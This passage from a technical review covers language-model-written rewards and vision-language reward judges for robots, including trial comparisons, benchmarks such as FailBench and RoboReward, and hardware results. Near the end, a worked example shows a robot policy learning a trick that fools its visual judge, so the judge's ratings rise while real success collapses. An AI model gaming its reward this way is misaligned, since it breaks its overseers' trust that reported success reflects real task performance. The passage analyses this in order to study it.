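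In simulation, the fixed form seems to help. Turcato and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten rewards with it and ten without it for each of three simple two-dimensional tasks, and trained ten agents on every reward. The agents consistently solved all three tasks with the fixed form, but were much less consistent without it. On the YuMi tasks, ARCHIE's rewards also did far better than a hand-written reward based only on distances. But that baseline is weak because it lacks the large success reward, so the comparison can't show how much GPT-4's own terms contributed.

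ARCHIE uses a camera to set up the simulation. GPT-4 picks out the objects named in the task description, one vision model finds them in the image, and another outlines them. The program then uses depth measurements to get their coordinates and places ready-made 3D models at the same positions in the simulator.

On the real robot, the arms follow the trajectory that the policy produced in simulation. The policy doesn't react to the real scene, so if a cube slips or starts 1 cm away from its measured position, the planned movement stays the same. This is a weaker test than policy transfer. It shows that the real arms could carry out the simulated movement and that the real objects behaved enough like the simulated ones. The paper and its video show the YuMi doing some of the ten tasks, but don't report how many attempts were made.

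### From a real scene to a simulator and back

Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation*, counted successes and failures. They used an xArm7, an arm with seven joints, to handle shoes and books. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, wrote part of each reward after looking at a photograph of the real scene. The method, called IKER, works as follows:

1. People film each object from all sides, and software builds a 3D model from the video. Cameras then locate the objects, and the models go into a simulator at the same positions.
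2. Software marks numbered points on the objects, and on fixed surfaces such as a shoe rack, in the photograph.
3. GPT-4o writes a short program that calculates where an object's points should end up, for example beside the points on another shoe.
4. A policy trains in simulation for about five minutes to move the points there.
5. The real arm runs the policy while a camera-based tracker follows the object.
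6. The robot takes a new photograph, and GPT-4o writes the reward for the next step or declares the task finished.

People set the rest of the reward. It rewards reaching the object, moving it in the right direction, bringing it close to the target and succeeding, and it penalises things like excessive force. GPT-4o supplies only the target positions, so its role is closer to the language model's role in Yu and colleagues' system than in Eureka.

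The four tasks were placing a shoe on a rack, pushing a shoe next to its partner, pushing a book and repositioning a book on a shelf. Each task had ten real arrangements, and an attempt succeeded if the points ended up within 5 cm of their targets on average. Patel and colleagues compared GPT-4o's targets with targets set by people. They also tried defining targets by a position and three rotation angles instead of points.

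| Source and form of the target | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person, points | 89% | 31 of 40 |
| Person, position and angles | 89% | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-4o, points | 76% | 26 of 40 |
| GPT-4o, position and angles | 32% | 10 of 40 |

With points as targets, success was about 11 percentage points lower on the real robot than in simulation, whether GPT-4o or people had set them. So GPT-4o's mistakes already showed up in simulation, and moving to hardware doesn't seem to have made them worse. On the real robot, GPT-4o's targets led to five fewer successes in 40 than people's, which could easily be chance. The difference in simulation is much more certain because each percentage averages over 5,000 runs. GPT-4o also had trouble with rotations, so its results depended heavily on the form of the target, while people's did not.

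Patel and colleagues tested domain randomisation separately, with targets set by people. Randomisation raised the real arm's successes from five to eight in ten attempts at placing the shoe, and from two to seven in ten at pushing it. Simulated success was slightly higher without randomisation, so anyone choosing by simulated scores alone would have left it out. On these two tasks, randomisation made a larger difference on the real robot than replacing GPT-4o's targets with a person's. It also seems to have mattered more than the choice of reward in DrEureka's walking trials.

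Some failures occurred because the arm's grasps differed from those in the simulator, or because objects moved unexpectedly when the arm pushed them. Others occurred because GPT-4o chose the wrong points, or used only one of an object's four points, which left the object's orientation unclear.

Errors add up over a longer task. The researchers had the robot push a box aside and then place two shoes on a rack, with a new reward for each step. In ten attempts, it completed the first step eight times, the first two steps five times and all three steps four times. VoxPoser, an older method that plans motions from model-written code without revising the plan, reached the same points five times, once and never, even though it was given the objects' true locations and the full plan in advance.

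### A trot chosen by watching videos

For a walking robot, the hard part may be describing a style of movement. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, October 2026) presents a search for rewards that describe such a style. For every attempt, the pipeline stores the reward program, the trained policy, the training statistics and a description of the robot's behaviour, which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes after watching videos. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads these records and, in three roles, proposes a change to one of the earlier rewards, criticises the proposal and makes the final choice. If a series of changes makes the behaviour worse, the search can go back to an earlier reward and try something else.

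The search covered seven tasks on four simulated bodies. A one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner had to move forward as fast as possible. A four-legged ant had to crawl sideways like a crab and creep like a spider. The four-legged Go2 had to trot, pace and canter. ROOT came first or second on every task, based on measurements of the robot's motion. On the canter, it scored 71%. The score fell to 20% without access to past attempts, and to 1% when video feedback was also removed.

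The researchers then ran the trotting policy on a physical Go2 without further training. The robot's own sensors supplied its joint positions and speeds, its rotation and the direction of gravity. It had no objects to locate. During training, the simulator had varied the floor's friction and the robot's mass, and included motor limits and delays.

In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, and the real robot kept this pattern. Sadikoglu and colleagues recorded seven or eight runs each for ROOT's policy, the manufacturer's controller and a controller trained on a hand-designed reward. ROOT's policy had the most regular rhythm and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs, but the manufacturer's controller brought each diagonal pair of feet down closer to the same moment on average.

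ROOT's policy also moved the robot's joints less abruptly than the manufacturer's controller, but this could be because it took fewer steps per second than either alternative. The measure of abruptness was jerk, which grows with the cube of the stepping frequency if the joints make the same movements, so stepping 20% more slowly would roughly halve it.

The hardware comparison can't show whether the generated reward caused the good trot, because the manufacturer's controller plans its movements with a model of the robot and doesn't learn from a reward. People also supplied part of the reward's design through the prompt, which for the trot required terms for body orientation, body height, the time each foot spends in the air, the timing of foot contacts and the spacing of the feet.

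The trot is also one of the tasks where ROOT's search made the least difference. In simulation, Eureka scored 80% on it and ROOT 87%, and the models that rated the videos gave both methods the same rating. Eureka scored only 1% on the canter, so testing the canter on the robot would have been more informative. Each hardware run ended when the robot left the camera's view or an operator had to intervene. The paper doesn't report how many runs ended in an intervention, so the measurements show how well the robot trotted but not how reliably.

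Choosing rewards by video could also favour movements that are hard on real motors. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) found that four vision-language models tended to rate a simulated humanoid's appearance higher in clips where its joints accelerated more sharply (average correlation 0.66). They added penalties for rough motion and adjusted the weights during training. This made the humanoid move more smoothly in one simulator, but the improvement didn't carry over to another simulator or to the Unitree G1 humanoid, even after they rescaled the penalty. Part of the problem is that measured joint acceleration depends on the length of the time steps a simulator uses to calculate motion. Changing the step length within a single simulator changed the measured acceleration by a factor of almost five, so a penalty weight that is right in one simulator can be badly wrong in another.

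### How much the trials show about the reward

The table compares these trials and adds Text2Touch, whose result appeared in the previous section. All the results are from physical robots.

| System | Robot and task | Object positions during the run | Number of runs | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | Panda arm: pick up and stack cubes | Image model and depth camera | Not given | None | Videos of success |
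| Language to Rewards | Mobile robot with one arm: push and grasp objects | Object detector and depth measurements, with a marker for the table | Not given | None | Videos of success |
| ARCHIE | Two-armed YuMi: some of ten tasks | None, after a camera has set up the simulation | Not given | None | Videos of success |
| IKER | xArm7: move shoes and books | Cameras and scanned 3D models | 40 per method | Targets set by people | 26 successes, against 31 |
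| ROOT | Go2: trot | Not needed | 7 or 8 per controller | Manufacturer's controller and a hand-designed reward | Most regular rhythm of the three |
| Text2Touch | Four-fingered hand: rotate objects | None; the policy uses touch and joint sensors | Ten objects, three axes, palm up and down | Human-written reward | Faster and more stable rotation |

Only IKER and Text2Touch isolate the model's contribution to the reward. IKER's comparison changes who sets the targets but leaves the perception, training and controller unchanged. Text2Touch likewise kept everything after the choice of reward the same as in the human-designed system. However, it compared a generated reward found by searching many candidates with a hand-tuned one. Its simulation results were also misleading about stability. Simulated episodes ended sooner with the generated rewards than with the human-written one (after about 24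 seconds instead of 27), but the generated reward led to more stable rotation on the real hand.

IKER is the only one of the six that both counts complete successes and failures on hardware and explains what went wrong. It is also the only one that tests randomisation separately.

None of the arm trials used a motion-capture system to follow the objects, so the robots had to deal with real camera errors. But the researchers made sensing easier in other ways, such as IKER's four fixed cameras and scan of every object, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have. Language to Rewards is the only trial in the table that computed its reward from real measurements as the robot moved, but it reports no success rate.

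Numbers from drones, road vehicles and humanoids are harder to find. *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes groups of robots that learn to keep formation using a reward that the language model Qwen2.5-72B rewrites after each evaluation. These robots reached a 100% success rate sooner than robots trained on a human-designed reward, but that comparison comes from evaluations during training, before any real-world deployment. Li and colleagues note in their survey that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator also works on a robot. In *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (2026), Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues list seven systems that generate rewards or training tasks, and class only DrEureka and Language to Rewards as evaluated on real robots. They count Text2Reward as a simulation study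 despite its trials on the Panda arm.

A video of a robot doing a task shows that transfer is possible with that robot, camera and scene. Without a count of attempts and successes, it is very little evidence of how often transfer works. A robot that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

Even IKER's 26 successes in 40 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 79%. If the true rates were 65% with GPT-4o's targets and 78% with a person's, researchers would need about 200 runs with each set of targets to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At three minutes per run, that would take 20 hours.

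## Rewards read from camera images

Most of the robots described so far trained in a simulator, where reward code can read exact positions. A robot that learns in a real kitchen or workshop also needs a reward, and usually has to get it from a camera. Reward code can't run directly on camera images. For example, the pushing reward in the first section needs the block's position, but a colour image contains only brightness values for each pixel.

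Success tests have the same problem, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a review of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour.

One solution is to use a perception system that finds the objects and passes their positions to the reward code, as in Yu and colleagues' trials. The other is to replace the code with a visual reward model. This model takes the instruction as an input, so using the same model on a new task is a case of reward reuse. Researchers can also test directly how well it scores trajectories by running it on videos of real robots.

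### Programs that call vision functions

The design closest to ordinary reward code is still a program, but it calls functions that locate things in a camera image. A language model reads the instruction and writes code that refers to points such as "the tip of the spout" or "the centre of the cup". Vision software finds those points in each frame, and the code turns their positions into a score or a target. Patel and colleagues' shoe and book tasks worked roughly like this.

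Wan and colleagues describe two other systems. In ReKep, a model expresses the goal as relations between points on objects, and a solver converts these relations into arm movements. In Code-as-Monitor, a model writes a program that checks such relations while the robot moves, using simplified shapes to keep the check fast. Neither system tests whether the generated relations describe the task correctly, whereas Eureka at least compares its rewards by task score.

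### Comparing an image with a description

Another design measures how well a camera image matches a description of the finished task. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, do this with CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images. The description might be "The cabinet drawer is fully open". CLIP converts it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and converts each camera image into another list of the same length. Its training makes the two lists similar when the picture matches the text. The reward starts from their cosine similarity:

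Φ = (image · text) / (|image| |text|)

This equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A closed drawer already looks similar to an open one, so the method also subtracts a penalty for resemblance to the first image.

The calculation takes about 5 milliseconds per image, fast enough to use at every step of training. The researchers tested it on frames from known stages of successful simulated episodes. The value rose from one stage to the next 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that first had a vision-language model describe the image in words. The test was very small. Four frames from each of six episodes would give 18 transitions between stages, and the value would have risen in 13 of them with this method and 12 with the other.

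The full reward adds a bonus for being nearly finished:

0.5 × (1 + progress since the last step) / (1 + exp(−10 (Φ − 0.7)))

At a similarity of 0.8, a robot that stops moving still receives about 0.37 per step from this term. Like the contact bonus in the theory section, the term can therefore give a robot more reward for stopping just short of the goal than for finishing. In the training experiments, Zhang and colleagues added their reward to the simulator's hand-written one, so the faster learning they report doesn't show that CLIP could replace a reward based on privileged state.

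### Choosing the better of two images

Vision-language models can also compare images instead of scoring them. RL-VLM-F, one of the methods in Wan and colleagues' review, trains a reward model on such preferences. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The robot tries the task and stores its camera images.
2. A vision-language model receives two images and the instruction, and chooses the image that is closer to the goal.
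3. A small network r learns to assign higher rewards to the preferred images. It treats the probability of preferring image A to image B as 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so a difference of 2 means a preference for A 88% of the time.
4. A policy trains on r, and its new images provide more pairs to compare.

The small network scores every step, so the large model doesn't have to. But the small network learns a reward for only one task, so the procedure has to be repeated with new comparisons for each new task.

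### Predicting progress from robot videos

Much of the recent work trains a model to estimate how much of a task the robot has completed. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) train such a model on videos of successful demonstrations. For frame t of a video with T frames, the correct answer is t/T, so the model should output 0.5 halfway through. If the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the correct answer is always 0.

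Successful demonstrations never show a robot undoing its work, so the researchers create examples of failure by playing part of a video backwards. A robot that has just grasped a cup then appears to drop it and move away. If a 20-frame video runs to frame 12 and then rewinds by four frames, the correct progress values rise to 0.60 and fall back to 0.40. The model sees all the frames up to the present, so it can tell whether a half-open door is opening or closing, which a single image can't show.

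The researchers tested the model in the Meta-World simulator on 17 tasks that it hadn't seen. On successful demonstrations, its output had a correlation of 0.83 with the time elapsed. An older model, Video-Language Critic, reached 0.64. GVL, which prompts a general-purpose model to estimate progress from shuffled frames, reached 0.52. LIV and RoboCLIP, which compare images or videos with text, had correlations close to zero without further training.

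Tracking progress through a successful video is an easy test, because progress always increases. The researchers also ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by their average reward. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82, and it fell to 0.56 without the rewound videos. When they gave the model each frame's position in the video, it tracked progress in successful demonstrations better but ranked attempts worse (0.71), probably because it had learned to give later frames more reward.

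The targets also assume that demonstrators progress at a constant rate. If a person pauses for a quarter of a demonstration, the model learns that doing nothing at that stage is worth 0.25.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate progress from successful videos and to learn from failures by comparing pairs of videos. It uses comparisons because it is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment, but easy to say that a successful attempt was better. This made it possible to use more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, simulators and videos of people. *Large Reward Models* (2026), which Wan and colleagues also discuss, trains one model to reward individual frames using about two dozen data sources.

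### Judging recorded attempts

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. The recordings came from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Three quarters of the failures were accidental. Each model received the instruction and the video or images, and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes that a model accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.50 whatever the mix of successes and failures. The table shows six of the models. In RoboFAC's own recordings, a person controlling the robot made mistakes deliberately. The assembly recordings show people using a robot to fit parts into a test board.

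| Model | Average over sources | Deliberate mistakes | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Even the best model was wrong about a quarter of the time, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that models can judge outcomes that depend on where an object went but struggle when success depends on physical contact, such as whether a gripper really holds an object. Their explanation fits the table, but they based it on an informal look at some of the errors. Deliberate mistakes may also be easier to see than accidental ones. Newer or larger general-purpose models might do better than those tested.

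All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored slightly or clearly worse than the general-purpose models they started from. The way their developers evaluated them partly explains this. RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures in the sample of its own recordings, but also 28 of the 30 successes. About 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures, so rejecting nearly every attempt gives 81% accuracy on that test.

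Other models tend to accept failed attempts as successes. When the evidence was unclear, Gemma often described the problem correctly in its reasoning and then judged the attempt a success anyway. More reasoning doesn't seem to solve this, since Gemma reasoned at greater length when it was wrong than when it was right. One source contains only failures, which makes it a direct test of this tendency. Gemini 3 Flash detected 40% of the source's 30 failures in the main test and 57% in a later run with different settings.

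### New robots, scenes and cameras

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade a robot's entire attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most public robot data shows successful demonstrations, so they created examples of failure by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with new instructions that the robot had carried out only partly or not at all. They also used RoboArena, a collection of real policy trials scored by humans.

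The paper compared 22 models on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, measuring each model's average error against grades from 1 to 5 that people had checked. If the five grades were equally common, answering 3 every time would give an error of 1.2. RoboReward-8B had the lowest error, 0.665, down from 0.892 before its special training. GPT-5 mini was second at 0.691.

The errors behind these averages varied widely between robots, scenes and camera views. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 on one set of household tasks to 1.366 on a two-armed robot at a table. Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 to 1.491. RoboReward-8B had an error of 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel, filmed from the robot's viewpoint, although its training data included videos from the same collection. The test tasks had different instructions from the training tasks but often used the same robots, so a low average error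 is weak evidence that the model would do well on a new robot.

RoboReward's special training helped on this benchmark but lowered its balanced accuracy on FailBench from 0.675 to 0.619. The artificial failures may be part of the reason. When Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model without them, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole benchmark but barely changed on the natural RoboArena trials (0.797 without them, 0.806 with them). The researchers conclude that varied artificial failures help a model generalise. The results could also mean that the model learned to recognise failures made by this particular method, which produced most of the benchmark's failures. The comparison with FailBench is also imperfect, because FailBench requires a yes or no rather than a grade.

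Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on new recordings from six scenes at three institutions, all unlike its training data. Across these and other benchmarks, the rank correlation between its rewards and the correct order was on average 14% higher than for earlier models, and Robometer was 32% better at telling successful attempts from poor ones. These are relative improvements, so they don't show how often the model was wrong.

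### What the camera doesn't show

In one FailBench recording, a robot tried to pick up some grapes, but its gripper never closed. The grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera, while two others showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and judged the attempt a success. In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma's reasoning described an apple in the bowl, which was visibly empty. The camera angle caused the first error but can't have caused the second, so better cameras would prevent only some mistakes.

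Hidden objects also cause problems for progress models. Zhang and colleagues recorded a successful demonstration in which two arms passed a sponge between them and scrubbed a plate, but their model's reward did not follow the robot's progress. They suggest this happened because the arms hid the sponge, the camera was badly placed, and the additional training videos included no two-armed robots.

Small details can disappear when a model shrinks the image. If the picture covers 80 cm of table and the model reduces it to 224 pixels across, as common versions of CLIP do, each pixel covers about 3.6 mm. A peg that stops 2 mm short of its correct depth would be almost impossible to detect. Navasardyan and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having Gemini 3 Flash choose the important part of the scene and then judge a close-up of it. Its balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average. The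 close-ups corrected 223 judgements but made 160 others wrong, and accuracy on assembly was still 0.59.

Brief events are also easy to miss. Twelve frames spread evenly over a one-minute video are about 5.5 seconds apart, so a slip that lasts one second has less than a 20% chance of being captured.

Cameras don't measure force. A video may show a surface bending, but it can't reliably distinguish a gentle touch from a dangerous one. The itch-scratching policy in the benchmark section is an example of behaviour that a robot should measure with a force sensor. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but the benchmark gives the models only images, so it doesn't show how much those recordings would help. If the robot has a force sensor, reward code could include a force limit in one line.

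### Training on unseen tasks in simulation

A model that is often wrong about recordings might still help a robot learn. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Video-Language Critic*. Their model learned to match videos with the right instructions and to give higher scores as a successful video went on. They trained it on 40 Meta-World tasks and held out ten others. Four of the ten were too hard to learn even with Meta-World's hand-written rewards, which left six for testing.

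On those six tasks, policies trained with the visual reward and a sparse success reward succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 41% for the sparse reward alone. (The paper's text gives the improvement as 34 percentage points, but these averages differ by 31.) Alakuijala and colleagues measured success after the amount of training that policies need to reach at least 98% with the hand-written reward, which is dense and uses exact state. The visual reward was therefore much better than the sparse one but well behind the hand-written one. The policies received the full simulator state, so only the visual reward used images.

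They then trained the model on 698,000 real-robot videos from many laboratories, only 0.33% of which showed the type of robot in the simulator. With this reward, success over 25 tasks averaged 63%, compared with 58% for the sparse reward. On the 13 harder tasks, the averages were 72% and 62%, and on the 12 easier ones there was almost no difference. Some of what the model learned from real videos transferred to a simulated robot, but the benefit was much smaller than with videos from the same simulator.

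ReWiND's policies faced a harder problem because they worked from images and the gripper's position. Zhang and colleagues used five demonstrations of each of 20 training tasks to train both the reward model and a starting policy, then trained the policy on eight unseen tasks for 100,000 steps each. The policies reached a success rate of 79%, about twice the rate with Video-Language Critic's reward. This figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. The researchers chose tasks on which the starting policy already behaved sensibly.

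### Learning on a physical robot

Zhang and colleagues next used their reward to train a real robot with two small arms. They used five demonstrations per training task for the reward model and ten for the starting policy. After about an hour of practice per task, the average success rate over five tasks rose from 12% to 68%. With Video-Language Critic's reward, it rose only from 8% to 10%.

The definition of an unseen task is broad, covering any task that needs new movements, looks different or comes with a new kind of instruction. Two of the five real-world tasks, separating cups and folding a towel, did not meet this definition. The other three were opening a bin surrounded by clutter, putting a cup on a plate, and putting "the fruit-colored object" in a box. Only the cup-and-plate task was chosen because it needs new movements, so the result is better evidence of adapting to variations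 than of learning completely new skills.

A person also watched the robot, reset the scene after each attempt and reported successes, which earned the robot a bonus. The researchers couldn't use a fixed progress value to detect success because the model's range of outputs varied between unseen tasks. Because a person reported successes, the robot never had to rely on the visual reward alone, and a policy that only looked successful would have missed the bonus.

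Lee and colleagues removed that protection. They started with a policy trained on demonstrations and let a WidowX arm practise two new tasks, giving it one reward at the end of each attempt. The reward came from a person, from RoboReward-8B, or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which is a general model with extra training for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
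|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

This is strong evidence that a visual reward can train a real robot without a person judging its attempts. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task, ten successes to two, is hard to explain by chance. The gap between RoboReward and the human reward is less certain with only 20 trials. However, the experiment covers two short tasks on one arm, and the reward model's training data included many videos of the same type of arm.

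Liang and colleagues report larger-scale benefits for Robometer. Policies succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative in several uses, including practice on a robot and choosing which recordings to learn from. Like ReWiND's fivefold improvement, these ratios can look impressive when the alternative rarely succeeds.

### How training multiplies a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge accepts 77% of successes and 23% of failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. (The equal error rates are an assumption, because FailBench doesn't report the two rates separately for most sources.) If a robot succeeds half the time, 77% of the attempts that the judge accepts are real successes. But a robot at the start of training may succeed only 5% of the time, as the WidowX did with the monkey. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would accept about 39 of the 50 successes and 219 of the 950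 failures, so only 15% of the rewarded attempts would be real successes.

These mistakes don't necessarily prevent a policy from learning the task. If they are random, a policy that succeeds with probability p receives an average reward of 0.23 + 0.54p, so succeeding more often is still the best way to increase its reward, although the noise slows learning.

Mistakes that depend on the robot's behaviour are more dangerous. Suppose that in 1% of attempts the robot fails but happens to hold its gripper in front of the object in a particular way. The judge wrongly accepts all of these attempts and 22% of other failures, so its overall false-positive rate is still 23%. In a simplified model of training, the robot repeats each type of behaviour in proportion to how often the judge accepted it in the previous round.

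| Round | Judge accepts | Real successes | Failures that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 5% | 23% |
| 4 | 81% | 59% | 86% |
| 10 | 94% | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 99% | 3% | 100% |

The robot improves at first. But the trick always earns a reward, while real success earns one only 77% of the time, so the robot eventually comes to rely on the trick. The judge's ratings keep rising as the robot gets worse at the task. If a second judge made mistakes at the same overall rates but at random, the robot's real success rate would reach 87% after four rounds and almost 100% after ten. Both judges would get the same score on a benchmark of recordings from before training.

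Wan and colleagues draw the same distinction without the calculation. A judge that is accurate on average is good enough for filtering recordings or ranking policies that were not trained on its scores. A training reward must meet a stricter standard, because training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the judge overrates. They found no shared benchmark that measures how easily robot policies can exploit different visual rewards.

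Some evidence suggests that average accuracy still matters a lot. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the success of policies trained on it. In the same study, policies trained on learned progress grades did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on a learned yes-or-no judgement did much worse. But these policies started from human demonstrations, so they were probably less likely to find strange ways to earn reward than policies that learn from scratch.

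Wan and colleagues suggest grading the policy before and after training with several judges that it never trained on. In the example, the training judge's acceptance rate rises by 68 percentage points between rounds 0 and 10, but real success rises by only 22, so a perfect panel would confirm about a third of the gain. Real judges may differ enough for this to work, since the FailBench models mostly made mistakes on different recordings. However, leaving out the two models that rejected nearly everything, all the others got the same 59 recordings wrong.

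### When a visual reward is worth using

The main advantage of a visual reward is that it works without a simulator or sensors that report the position of every object. One model can also cover many tasks, including some with cloth or clutter that are hard to describe with a few variables. RoboReward's trials show that visual rewards can be good enough for real learning, at least when the starting policy is reasonable and the result is easy to see.

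Reward code is a better choice when the robot can measure what matters for the task, because it is easier to inspect and can use force or precise distances directly. In Yang and colleagues' test on real-robot recordings, reward code almost always ranked successes above failures. This result isn't comparable with FailBench's 0.77, because comparing two attempts is easier than judging one.

A pipeline can also use both, as RDA does. As BIRD found, the vision-language model's ratings can be wrong, especially for good policies, but no policy trains directly on them. The search can exploit the model's mistakes only by choosing among a few dozen policies, so it has far fewer chances to do so than a robot that receives a visual reward at every step.
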